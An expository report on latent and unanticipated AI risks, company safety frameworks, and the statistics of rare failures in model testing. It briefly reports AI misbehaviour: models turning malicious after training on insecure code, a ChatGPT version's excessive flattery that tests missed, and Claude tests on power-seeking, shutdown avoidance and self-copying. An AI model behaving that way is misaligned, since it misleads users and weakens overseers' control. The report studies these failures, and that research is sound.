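# Latent and unanticipated risks of AI: why they are hard to find and why companies have little reason to look

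## How AI models are built, tested and released, and the argument in outline

Latent and unanticipated risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are dangers that are present in a system before anyone has recognised a harm from them, or that nobody has described closely enough to test for. Hidden faults are an old problem in engineering and medicine, but they are harder to find in AI because developers do not write down how a modern model will behave and so cannot look it up. The companies that build the largest models earn their income by releasing them, and they may have little reason to search for dangers that nobody has identified.

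### From raw text to a working product

This report is about general-purpose AI models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from writing and coding to operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than a hundred experts helped prepare, divides the making of such a system into six stages. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones.

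Developers first collect text, and often images and sound, from across the internet. They remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, then convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. They then pre-train the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word in a piece of text. The model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. When a prediction is wrong, the training program shifts the weights slightly so that the same mistake becomes less likely. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but which developers have not yet shaped for a particular use.

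Developers shape the base model's behaviour in post-training. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Some scores reflect the preferences of people who rate the answers. Others come from automatic checks, which work where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Developers typically alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specification.

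Developers turn a model into a product by adding a chat window, filters that block harmful requests and answers, web access, and software that lets the model plan and use tools. Then they deploy the system, which means making it available for real use, whether to their own staff or to the public. After release they collect feedback, track performance and change the system, often through more fine-tuning. The system people use six months after release may therefore differ from the one the company tested.

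Nobody writes rules for what the model will do at any point in this process. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) call this property emergence, meaning that behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term "foundation model" for models of this kind. Their example of emergence is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor. GPT-3 could do a new task given only a description of it in the user's request, an ability that OpenAI had not specifically trained it to have and that nobody had expected. This surprise was welcome, but models can also develop unwelcome behaviour that nobody trained for or expected.

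In ordinary software, an engineer can find the line of code that handles a negative amount entered by a customer. A model has no such line, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Several companies publish a specification of how they want their models to behave and use it as a target for training, but the model does not execute it clause by clause. The scores used in training also measure only part of what developers want, since a model can predict the next word well without being accurate and useful.

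### How companies test, and what they promise

Developers cannot tell how a model will behave from how it was built, so they have to test it. An evaluation is a set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. Some evaluations measure general ability, for instance with software engineering problems. Others test for a dangerous skill, such as helping with a cyberattack. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system behave badly so that its developers can find the fault. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, describes red teamers as "actively seeking vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse".

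An evaluation stays the same from one model to the next, which makes scores comparable, whereas a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. A red team's findings depend a good deal on its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can reach. Its brief may be narrow, such as chemical weapons, or open. Companies have one more check at release. Bommasani and colleagues note that large deployments commonly go to a growing share of users in steps, so that an early fault reaches fewer people.

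Developers consider the results when making decisions about release, and many of the largest have published rules for doing so, called safety frameworks. A safety framework covers which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do about them. Its core is usually a set of conditional promises. For example, a company may promise to tighten its security, restrict how people can use a model and monitor that use if tests show that the model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon.

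Companies began publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have since joined. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The policies were voluntary at first, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly includes them in reporting requirements. As deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached in 2026, five of the largest developers issued fuller versions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes these for sometimes lacking numerical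 thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions.

The frameworks change quickly. METR's online index, *Published company policies*, lists versions of the framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, with four dated between February and May 2026. The risks that the frameworks cover have changed less. In Bengio and colleagues' comparison of the twelve frameworks, most concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act with a high degree of autonomy. A few cover other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale (Nvidia) and child sexual exploitation (Cohere). All of these are dangers that somebody has already thought of.

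### Scale and pace in late 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced at the end of July that it had passed a billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September. Other companies' software also runs on OpenAI's models, and earlier in the year OpenAI reported that its interfaces for developers were handling more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. At this scale, even a rare fault can occur often. If each of 1.2 billion people held one conversation a week, a fault that appeared in one conversation in ten million would appear about 120 times a week. Because developers build many products on the same few models, a flaw in one model can also pass into all the products built on it.

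The 1.2 billion figure comes from OpenAI's yearly event for developers, where the company made more than twenty announcements in one day. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese technology blogger's record of the event, lists GPT-6.1 Sol, a model that comes close to the company's flagship GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, and "dots", which are always-on personal assistants. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and it keeps working while its owner is not looking (爱范儿, *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结*, 2026). Anthropic had released two new models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, just days earlier. Rival companies are thus releasing models within days of one another, and some releases change what people use AI for as well as how good it is.

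### The argument in five premises

The claim that companies search too little for latent and unanticipated risks rests on five premises:

1. Some risks of AI systems are latent or unanticipated.
2. Directed testing, which checks a system for dangers named in advance, tends to miss them.
3. Broad inquiry, meaning research that does not limit its questions, disciplines, settings and participants to such named dangers, finds more of them.
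4. Broad inquiry earns little for the company that pays for it.
5. Companies therefore do less of it than society needs.

Any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true. Small doubts about each premise also add up. Someone who thinks each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true should put the chance that all of them are true at only about 33 per cent.

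Few people would deny that some AI risks are hard to foresee. Qiao and colleagues include the possibility of serious dangers that nobody can fully foresee or contain in advance among the defining features of advanced AI. It is less clear how much these risks matter. If the unidentified dangers turn out to be small compared with those companies already list, very little follows from the fact that some risks are hard to foresee.

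Directed testing misses unanticipated risks almost by definition, since nobody can build a test for a danger that nobody has described. Whether it also misses latent risks that someone has described is an empirical question, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) count unknown risks among the things that existing techniques capture poorly. They find that company frameworks mostly cover what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and give less coverage to the setting in which people use it. They also relay a warning that lists of risks can give a false sense of completeness. However, red teams sometimes find faults they were not looking for, and the more often this happens, the weaker the premise that directed testing misses these risks.

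The failings of directed testing do not establish the case for broad inquiry, because broad inquiry could fail too. Some faults might appear only once hundreds of millions of people are using a system, and no earlier research, however broad, would have found them. If so, the money would do more good in monitoring and quick repair.

A company might profit from broad inquiry. Customers may pay more for a product they trust, an early discovery may prevent a lawsuit, and a study of how people use a model may improve the next one. Even if broad inquiry earns little, that alone doesn't establish the final step of the argument. A company may still do it because its founders and staff care about safety for its own sake, or because a law requires it. The final step also depends on how much broad inquiry society needs. If the inquiry costs more than the harm it prevents, a company that does little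 of it is doing about the right amount.

### An early version of the economic premises

Bommasani and colleagues set out much of the economic reasoning in a Stanford report in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They say that competition for customers gives companies reason to make their models more accurate, reliable, safe and efficient and to search for new uses, which can do a great deal of good. But they argue that companies underinvest where "shareholders are unable to capture the value of innovation". Drug companies, for example, have little incentive to spend heavily on malaria treatments because the poor people who need them cannot afford them. Technology companies likewise have little incentive to build things that would improve the lives of poor and marginalised people. Commercial incentives can also lead companies to ignore externalities, which are costs or benefits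 that fall on people other than those who decide. The report's examples include effects on workers whom the technology displaces and on the quality of the information a democracy depends on.

This argument rests on economic principle, gives no figures on what AI companies spend, and concerns products for the poor more than research into risk. The malaria comparison applies only partly. Malaria is a known disease with known patients who lack money, while the people threatened by an undiscovered AI risk may have plenty of money but do not know there is anything to pay for. The point about externalities applies more closely, because a company that finds a danger to people who are not its customers pays to find it, while most of the benefit goes to others.

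By 2026 Bengio and colleagues were applying the reasoning directly to safety. They write that private companies may have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The Stanford group listed safety among the qualities that commerce can reward, so they did not think that markets always neglect it. It is still unclear whether commerce also rewards companies for addressing faults that no customer has heard of.

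Bommasani and colleagues, who worked at a university themselves, looked to universities to fill the gap. Universities exist to produce and share knowledge, and they bring together computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers and ethicists, so they can pursue research that industry would not prioritize. But Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that few academic researchers could afford to train models of this size. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also keep models for internal use that are more capable than the ones they release, and outside researchers have little chance to study these internal models.

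## What makes a risk latent, unanticipated, neglected or concealed

The argument's first premise is that some risks of AI systems are latent or unanticipated. A latent risk is one whose cause is already present in a system or its use but has not yet produced a recognised harm. An unanticipated risk is one that nobody, or nobody in a stated group, had described specifically enough to build a test for it. Whether a risk is latent therefore depends on what has happened so far, while whether it was unanticipated depends on what people had written or said beforehand.

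A risk is neglected if somebody has described it but the company responsible for the system does not study it. It is concealed if the company knows of it and does not disclose it. More research can uncover what a company has neglected, but it adds little if the company already has the finding and is withholding it.

The "cause" in the definition of a latent risk is what risk managers call a risk source. Ziosi and colleagues take their definition of a risk source from an international standard, which covers anything that could give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other things. Unlike high voltage, which is dangerous in itself, poor data or a badly specified objective does damage only through what it leads a system or its users to do. Most latent risks in AI will involve indirect sources like these, because a model's weights have no effect until someone runs the model.

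A risk is latent until it harms someone and someone recognizes the cause. It can stay latent after an engineer has found the fault, if nobody repairs it. The product may even be injuring people already, while their doctors blame something else.

A risk is unanticipated by a particular group at a particular time. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the petroleum industry often calls a risk "unknown" if the institution did not expect it, even when somebody knew of it. Similarly, if an academic paper describes a danger but nobody at an AI company has read it, the risk is both unanticipated and neglected within that company. For the world as a whole, a risk cannot be both, since nobody can neglect a danger that nobody has described.

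| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Latent, anticipated and studied | A crack in a bridge whose owners inspect it for cracks |
| Latent and unanticipated | The tendency of some models trained to write insecure code to give malicious answers on other subjects, before researchers reported it in 2025 |
| Latent and neglected | Possible harm to an unborn child from a medicine that its maker has never studied in pregnancy |
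| Latent and concealed | A fuel tank that ruptured in the maker's own crash tests, in a car that the maker sells without a warning and that has not yet hurt a customer |
| No longer latent, and unanticipated | A cancer that doctors trace to a dust nobody had suspected of causing it |
| No longer latent, and concealed | Lung disease that factory owners have seen in their own workers and do not report |

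### Where the ideas come from

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton observed that almost everyone who had written about society had touched on unanticipated consequences, but under so many different names that nobody had analysed them systematically. He listed five causes. People may be ignorant of things that affect the outcome. They may make an error, for instance by assuming that a new case resembles past ones. They may want the intended result so badly that they ignore any others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their basic values to act in a certain way, whatever the consequences. Finally, a public prediction may turn out wrong because it changes what people do.

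Ignorance and error lead to risks that are unanticipated in the sense used here, while the immediacy of interest is closer to neglect. Muller's *A Mertonian Toolkit* describes it as a structured inattention, in which people narrow what they treat as relevant to what they want now. Merton put all three under one heading, but the economic case against AI companies depends mainly on this kind of inattention. A developer that didn't know about a risk might welcome a study that revealed it, but might not if it were in a hurry to release a product.

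Merton also gave "latent" one of its modern meanings. The latent functions of an institution are consequences outside its stated purpose that the people in it may not notice. In Muller's example, a school exists to teach but also keeps young people out of the labour market for some years. Such effects can be good, bad or mixed. The definition of latent risk borrows Merton's idea of a consequence that nobody has yet recognised.

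The idea that the cause is already in place comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) defines latent failures as decisions or actions whose damaging effects may lie dormant for a long time and appear only when they combine with a local trigger. One of Reason's cases is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. The crew made the immediate mistake, but they were overworked and understaffed, and managers were pressing them to keep to a tight schedule. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had also left the ship lying nose-down. Reason argued that each factor in such an accident is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

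Reason supported this with an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984. Investigators had identified 387 root causes, and Reason reckoned that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them. Most of the others originated in maintenance or managers' decisions. Investigators assigned these causes afterwards, so they show that much of the trouble was present before the events, but not that anyone could have found it in time.

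Reason's paper compares latent failures to "resident pathogens" in the body and concedes that the comparison would be of no use if people could identify the pathogens only after an accident. Reason answers that nobody can foresee all the triggers of an accident, but people can assess the pathogens if they have enough access to the system and enough knowledge of it. AI developers have the access but often lack the knowledge, because they cannot trace how a model arrives at its behaviour. Outside researchers frequently lack both. People can therefore assess latent failures in AI only as far as methods for examining models allow.

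A decade later Reason had changed the term to "latent conditions". *Human error* (Reason, 2000) explains that they arise from decisions by designers, builders and managers, and that these decisions may be mistaken "but they need not be". Likewise, an AI training method can be the sensible choice given everything known at the time and still leave a fault in the model, so a latent risk is not evidence that somebody made a mistake.

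The economist Frank Knight drew a different distinction, between risk and uncertainty, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people know, by calculation or from past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, as a fire insurer with long records does, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group. Most of what people call AI risk would be uncertainty in Knight's terms, including dangers that companies describe in detail. For example, developers can test whether a model helps a novice with a biological weapon, but they have no record of past cases from which to estimate how often such help would end in an attack. Knight came closest to discussing the unanticipated in a remark added "for completeness" about occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of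 judgement.

### Unknown unknowns, rare events and new abilities

"Unknown unknowns", a phrase Donald Rumsfeld made famous in 2002 when he was US defence secretary, are things we don't know we don't know. The phrase is narrower than "unanticipated" as used here. If someone vaguely worries that chatbots may change how children make friends, the danger is a known unknown, because that person is aware of not knowing something. The risk is still unanticipated if nobody has turned the worry into a question that a study could answer.

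Rare events are often well anticipated. Engineers can describe a flood that comes once in a thousand years and build a dam to withstand it. In AI, a rare fault is hard to find because it takes so many trials to see it. If a fault appears in one conversation in ten million, a tester who runs ten thousand conversations has about one chance in a thousand of seeing it, even if the tester knows what to look for.

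An unexpected ability, such as those GPT-3 showed, becomes a risk only when it can lead to harm. Risks can also appear without any new ability, as when large numbers of people begin to confide in a chatbot that has not changed. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they fail to anticipate a dangerous capability and, separately, the chance that they fail to detect one when a model acquires it. The first depends on imagination and research and the second on the quality of the tests, so a developer could do well on either and badly on the other.

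### A bridge, a mineral and a policy document

In May 2021 inspectors found a crack in the bridge that carries I-40 over the Mississippi, and the authorities closed the bridge. WJE's *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (2021) traces the crack to a bad weld made when the steel plates were fabricated in the late 1960s or early 1970s. The Independent reported that the weld had probably cracked within hours of its completion and then stayed unchanged for years. An ultrasonic inspection in 1982 missed the defect, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and the first fracture was on an inner face that is not visible in conventional inspections. The crack was visible by 2016, but an inspector missed it.

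The risk of cracking in the I-40 bridge was latent for about half a century, but it was not unanticipated. UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022) reports that highway authorities had long known the bridge's design, materials and date of construction made it vulnerable to cracking. They had anticipated this kind of fault. Nobody had predicted the particular crack, but nobody needed to, because the same ultrasonic test works on any weld. The case supports the premise that directed testing can miss latent risks that people have already described. It does not support broad inquiry, because the remedy was to inspect more carefully for a known danger.

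Asbestos is harder to classify. The diseases it causes usually appear decades after exposure. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1930 two British government investigators, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, found scarring of the lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined, and dust regulations followed. Yet in 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that the less said about asbestos, the better off they were. Asbestos was not firmly linked to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, until Christopher Wagner and colleagues did so in 1960. Their evidence included patients who had never worked with asbestos but had lived near South African mines.

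The four terms apply to a particular harm, at a particular date, from a particular group's point of view, so it makes little sense to ask whether "asbestos", or "AI", is an unanticipated risk. By 1930 doctors had recognised that asbestos scarred the lungs, so that risk was no longer latent for the workforce as a whole, although a young worker might not develop the disease for another thirty years. Mesothelioma was still latent, and hardly anyone had thought of it. Simpson's company was concealing the danger of scarring and probably did not know about mesothelioma.

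Denial also makes concealment harder to identify. Reason, drawing on work by Ron Westrum, describes organisations that punish or dismiss whistleblowers and remove their observations from the record, which is concealment. Other organisations keep the observer on but dispute the observation. If the managers sincerely think the observer is wrong, they do not know of the risk and so, by definition, are not concealing it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the doubt is sincere or convenient, so many accusations of concealment will remain unproven.

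In the March 2025 version of its safety framework, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said it was still consulting experts and did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues object that the same document promises a compelling case that no danger outside the company's evaluations carries substantial risk, and they see persuasion as an obvious counterexample. The objection is fair, but "neglected" is too strong because the company was taking advice on the danger, and "concealed" is wrong because it named the danger in public. Researchers can measure how far a model's arguments shift people's stated opinions, so ordinary persuasion is anticipated. Persuasion far beyond human ability is harder to test for, because nobody has seen an example of it.

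### Has somebody foreseen everything?

If naming a danger were enough to anticipate it, few dangers would be unanticipated. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Almost any later case of a misbehaving model could be read as confirming his warning, and science fiction would cover much of the rest. If such warnings counted as anticipation, the trouble with AI companies would be that they do not heed them, and the money for open-ended research would be better spent acting on the warnings that exist.

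The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead answered a similar point in 1916. He said that Aristotle and later logicians had come very near to the theory of the logical variable, but that coming near to a theory is very different from grasping its precise application. In his words, "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, takes this to mean that the first person to state a result is rarely the first to understand it completely.

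One way to apply Whitehead's distinction is to ask whether a description is specific enough to test. It has to name the conditions, the behaviour to look for and the observation that would count as finding it, so that a competent stranger could build the test without needing a new idea. Wiener's warning was true and important, but it gives no one a reason to train a model on insecure code and then question it about something unrelated, so it would not have led anyone to the fault this test reveals.

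This standard is imprecise. A skilled tester can design a test from a remark that a beginner could not use, so the same remark may anticipate a risk for one reader but not for another. Hindsight adds to the problem by making old warnings seem more precise than they were. To reduce this bias, one could give the warning to testers who do not know the outcome and see whether they build a test that would have caught the fault.

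The standard also leaves open how widely a description must have circulated. A 1997 European product liability case, summarised in BIICL's *Commission v UK*, raised a similar question. It concerned a defence for producers whose product had a defect that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not reveal. The court judged this by the most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of what the producer knew, but counted only knowledge that was accessible when the product went on sale. A similar rule would suit AI. It would count a warning in an obscure paper if developers could reasonably have found it, but not a rival's confidential memo.

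Some risks can be described precisely but not tested before release. For example, someone could predict that heavy use of AI tutors will lower pupils' exam results after five years, and specify exactly how to measure the fall. It would be odd to call that risk unanticipated just because no laboratory can check it in advance. "Test" should therefore include measurement after release, which makes the unanticipated class somewhat smaller than if only tests before release counted.

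### The size of a class that nobody has described

Even if unanticipated risks exist, nobody can inspect them to see how large they are. A critic may therefore say that the first premise is empty, because it would be true whether the risks were trivial faults or catastrophes.

Collman and colleagues think developers should estimate the probability of harm from undescribed risks anyway, even if they have to guess, and revise the estimate as they learn more. They note that NASA often publishes estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure, along with the thresholds at which it would halt. None of the five company frameworks they reviewed, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, provided for estimating probabilities. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, so they expect an honest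 estimate to be high. But one can accept their request without sharing that expectation, because a company that leaves undescribed risks out of its calculation is in effect guessing that their probability is zero.

There is some basis for a better guess. Knight held that even true uncertainties show "some tendency toward regularity" when grouped by almost any common element. One could count how many serious faults in past AI models nobody had described beforehand. Suppose a third were missing from the risk lists of the time, and a developer puts the risk from the dangers on its current list at 2 per cent. A first guess for the risk from everything else would then be about 1 per cent.

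Recorded incidents would be a poor basis for guessing which risks remain undiscovered, and they could mislead in more than one direction. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted publicity over those that were most probable or most severe. A warning can also be what Merton called a self-defeating prediction. If it leads people to prevent the harm, there is no incident to count, so the record makes surprises look more common than they are. New models may also fail in ways that old ones could not. Statisticians can estimate how many kinds of fault remain unseen from how many have turned up only once, but that estimate does not show how bad the worst of them is.

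A reliable figure would still not be enough to decide how much to spend on looking, since even large risks may be impossible to find before release. The decision also depends on how much of the danger a search could uncover in time, given what tests and other methods can detect.

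## What a clean test result can and cannot show

Suppose a company tests a model 10,000 times for a particular fault and never sees it. The fault may be absent, or it may be too rare to have appeared in those tests. A short calculation shows how common it could still be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one test. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds on another, the chance that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that would make a clean run as unlikely as 5 per cent:

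(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. If the rate were higher, fewer than 5 per cent of runs of n tests would have no failures.

After 10,000 clean tests, the model could still fail in 3 of every 10,000 replies. At a billion replies a day, a modest figure for a service with more than a billion weekly users, that could mean up to 300,000 failures a day.

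| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. People who monitor the safety of medicines use the same rule when a trial shows no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to their work, warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is.

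AI developers often report clean test results without saying how high the failure rate could still be. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's published figure of 0.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on one kind of misbehaviour. It also cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a misgrading rate as high as about one in 930 runs.

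In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares two secret passwords safely. A plain comparison can take slightly longer when more of the password is right, which helps an attacker guess it. In 2,000 attempts, typically neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one failed, so the test could not show whether the extra training had helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that it had.

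### Kinds of failure that have not turned up yet

The rule of three applies to a failure that testers can already recognise. A different formula estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures seen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the formula while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

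Suppose testers have collected 2,000 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 60 of those kinds have only one example. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 60/2,000, or 3 per cent. If the testers shuffled the 2,000 failures, the last one would be of a kind not seen earlier in the pile only if it were the sole example of its kind, and the chance of that is 60 in 2,000. The chance that the next failure they find will be of a new kind should be about the same.

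If this model fails once in 10,000 replies and gives a billion replies a day, it will fail 100,000 times a day, and about 3,000 of those failures will be of kinds the testers never saw. That 3 per cent of failures might belong to two kinds or to two thousand, so the estimate does not show that the testers have found 97 per cent of all the kinds.

The margin of error can also be wide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds however common or rare each kind of failure is. For 2,000 independent failures, it puts the true figure within about 11 percentage points of the estimate, with 95 per cent confidence. If the estimate is 3 per cent, the true figure could in principle be 14 per cent. This is a worst case, and the error is usually much smaller.

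*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the method into software testing by treating program behaviours as an ecologist treats species. Böhme tested it with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Over a total of 8.2 months of running time on six programs, the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as testing went on.

The method can help even when testers have found no failures, if they sort all of the program's behaviour into kinds, not just its errors. A first error would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of seeing one on the next test cannot exceed the chance of seeing any new kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the latter as an upper bound on the remaining risk. The method is harder to apply to a language model. A program follows one path or another through its code, but people have to decide whether two long replies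 are of the same kind, and the estimate changes with how finely they sort them.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

Both formulas require the tests to be a random sample of real use. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into one for another. A general-purpose model's uses vary far more than an operating system's. Customers also alter the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, found that small changes to an application can alter its behaviour unpredictably, and that a customer's fine-tuning may override built-in safety features.

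Red teams deliberately test where they expect failures instead of sampling at random. That makes them better at finding faults, but a clean result from a red team does not set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Following up a discovery also distorts the Good–Turing estimate. If a tester finds a new kind of failure and then produces twenty variations of it, that kind no longer counts as seen only once, so the estimated chance of encountering another new kind falls even though the model has not changed.

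Failures also cluster on particular questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared 34 models on medical questions. Without reference material, the models made high-risk errors in 12 per cent of answers overall, but the rate ranged from 53 to 97 per cent on the 15 worst questions. A test without those questions would have made the models look much safer.

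Repeating the same prompts does little to solve this. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used 90 prompts and 9,000 replies per model. If some prompts reliably trigger a fault and others never do, the test contains only 90 independent trials. Even if all 9,000 replies had been clean, by the rule of three as many as 1 prompt in 30 could trigger the fault. Treating each reply as an independent trial would wrongly lower that limit to 1 in 3,000.

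Clustering also weakens the case for having one system check another. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program, then ran them on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. If two AI filters each miss one dangerous reply in 1,000, together they would miss only one in a million if their misses were independent, but still one in 1,000 if they missed the same replies.

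Finally, testers count a failure as a success if their scoring rule does not recognise it. If the rule catches a fraction s of real failures, the ceiling after n clean tests is about 3/(n × s), not 3/n. Catching only half of them doubles the ceiling, and if the rule catches none, the tests set no ceiling, however many the company runs. This is how OpenAI's tests could miss the excessive flattery in a 2025 version of ChatGPT. Even for familiar dangers, the number of failures counted depends on how testers define a failure. The repeated-prompt study used three definitions: harmful replies only; those plus replies in which the model should have refused but did not; and both of these plus gibberish.

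### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Tests differ from real use in size as well as content. The best way to address the difference in size comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. They wanted to predict failures at a scale much larger than the test, including failures that had not yet occurred.

The method used by Jones and colleagues works because a model can give different answers to the same question. A prompt that the model refuses once might still produce dangerous instructions in one of a thousand tries. They call the chance of such a reply the prompt's elicitation probability, and estimate it by asking the same question many times or from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. This lets them estimate the risk from a prompt even if it has never produced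 a harmful reply.

Jones and colleagues then look at the riskiest prompts in the test and estimate how much riskier the worst prompt would be in a larger sample. The approach comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a rare flood from records of smaller ones. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

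Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the bad reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −4 and −3, so the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to −2.25 at 10,000 prompts and about −1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 would therefore produce the bad reply about 2 per cent of the time, roughly 20 times as often as the riskiest prompt in a test of 1,000.

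Jones and colleagues tested this method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72 per cent across the full range of test sizes. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts.

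They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many standing instructions. The forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. A model may also act differently on a real task than its answers to such questions suggest.

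A forecast within a factor of ten is much more useful than a test result of zero. But the largest increase Jones and colleagues tested was a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion replies is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to work at that scale, though checking it before release would take far more queries than they could run. They also drew the test and the simulated real use from the same pool of prompts, so the results do not show what happens when users find new purposes for a model or attackers adapt to it.

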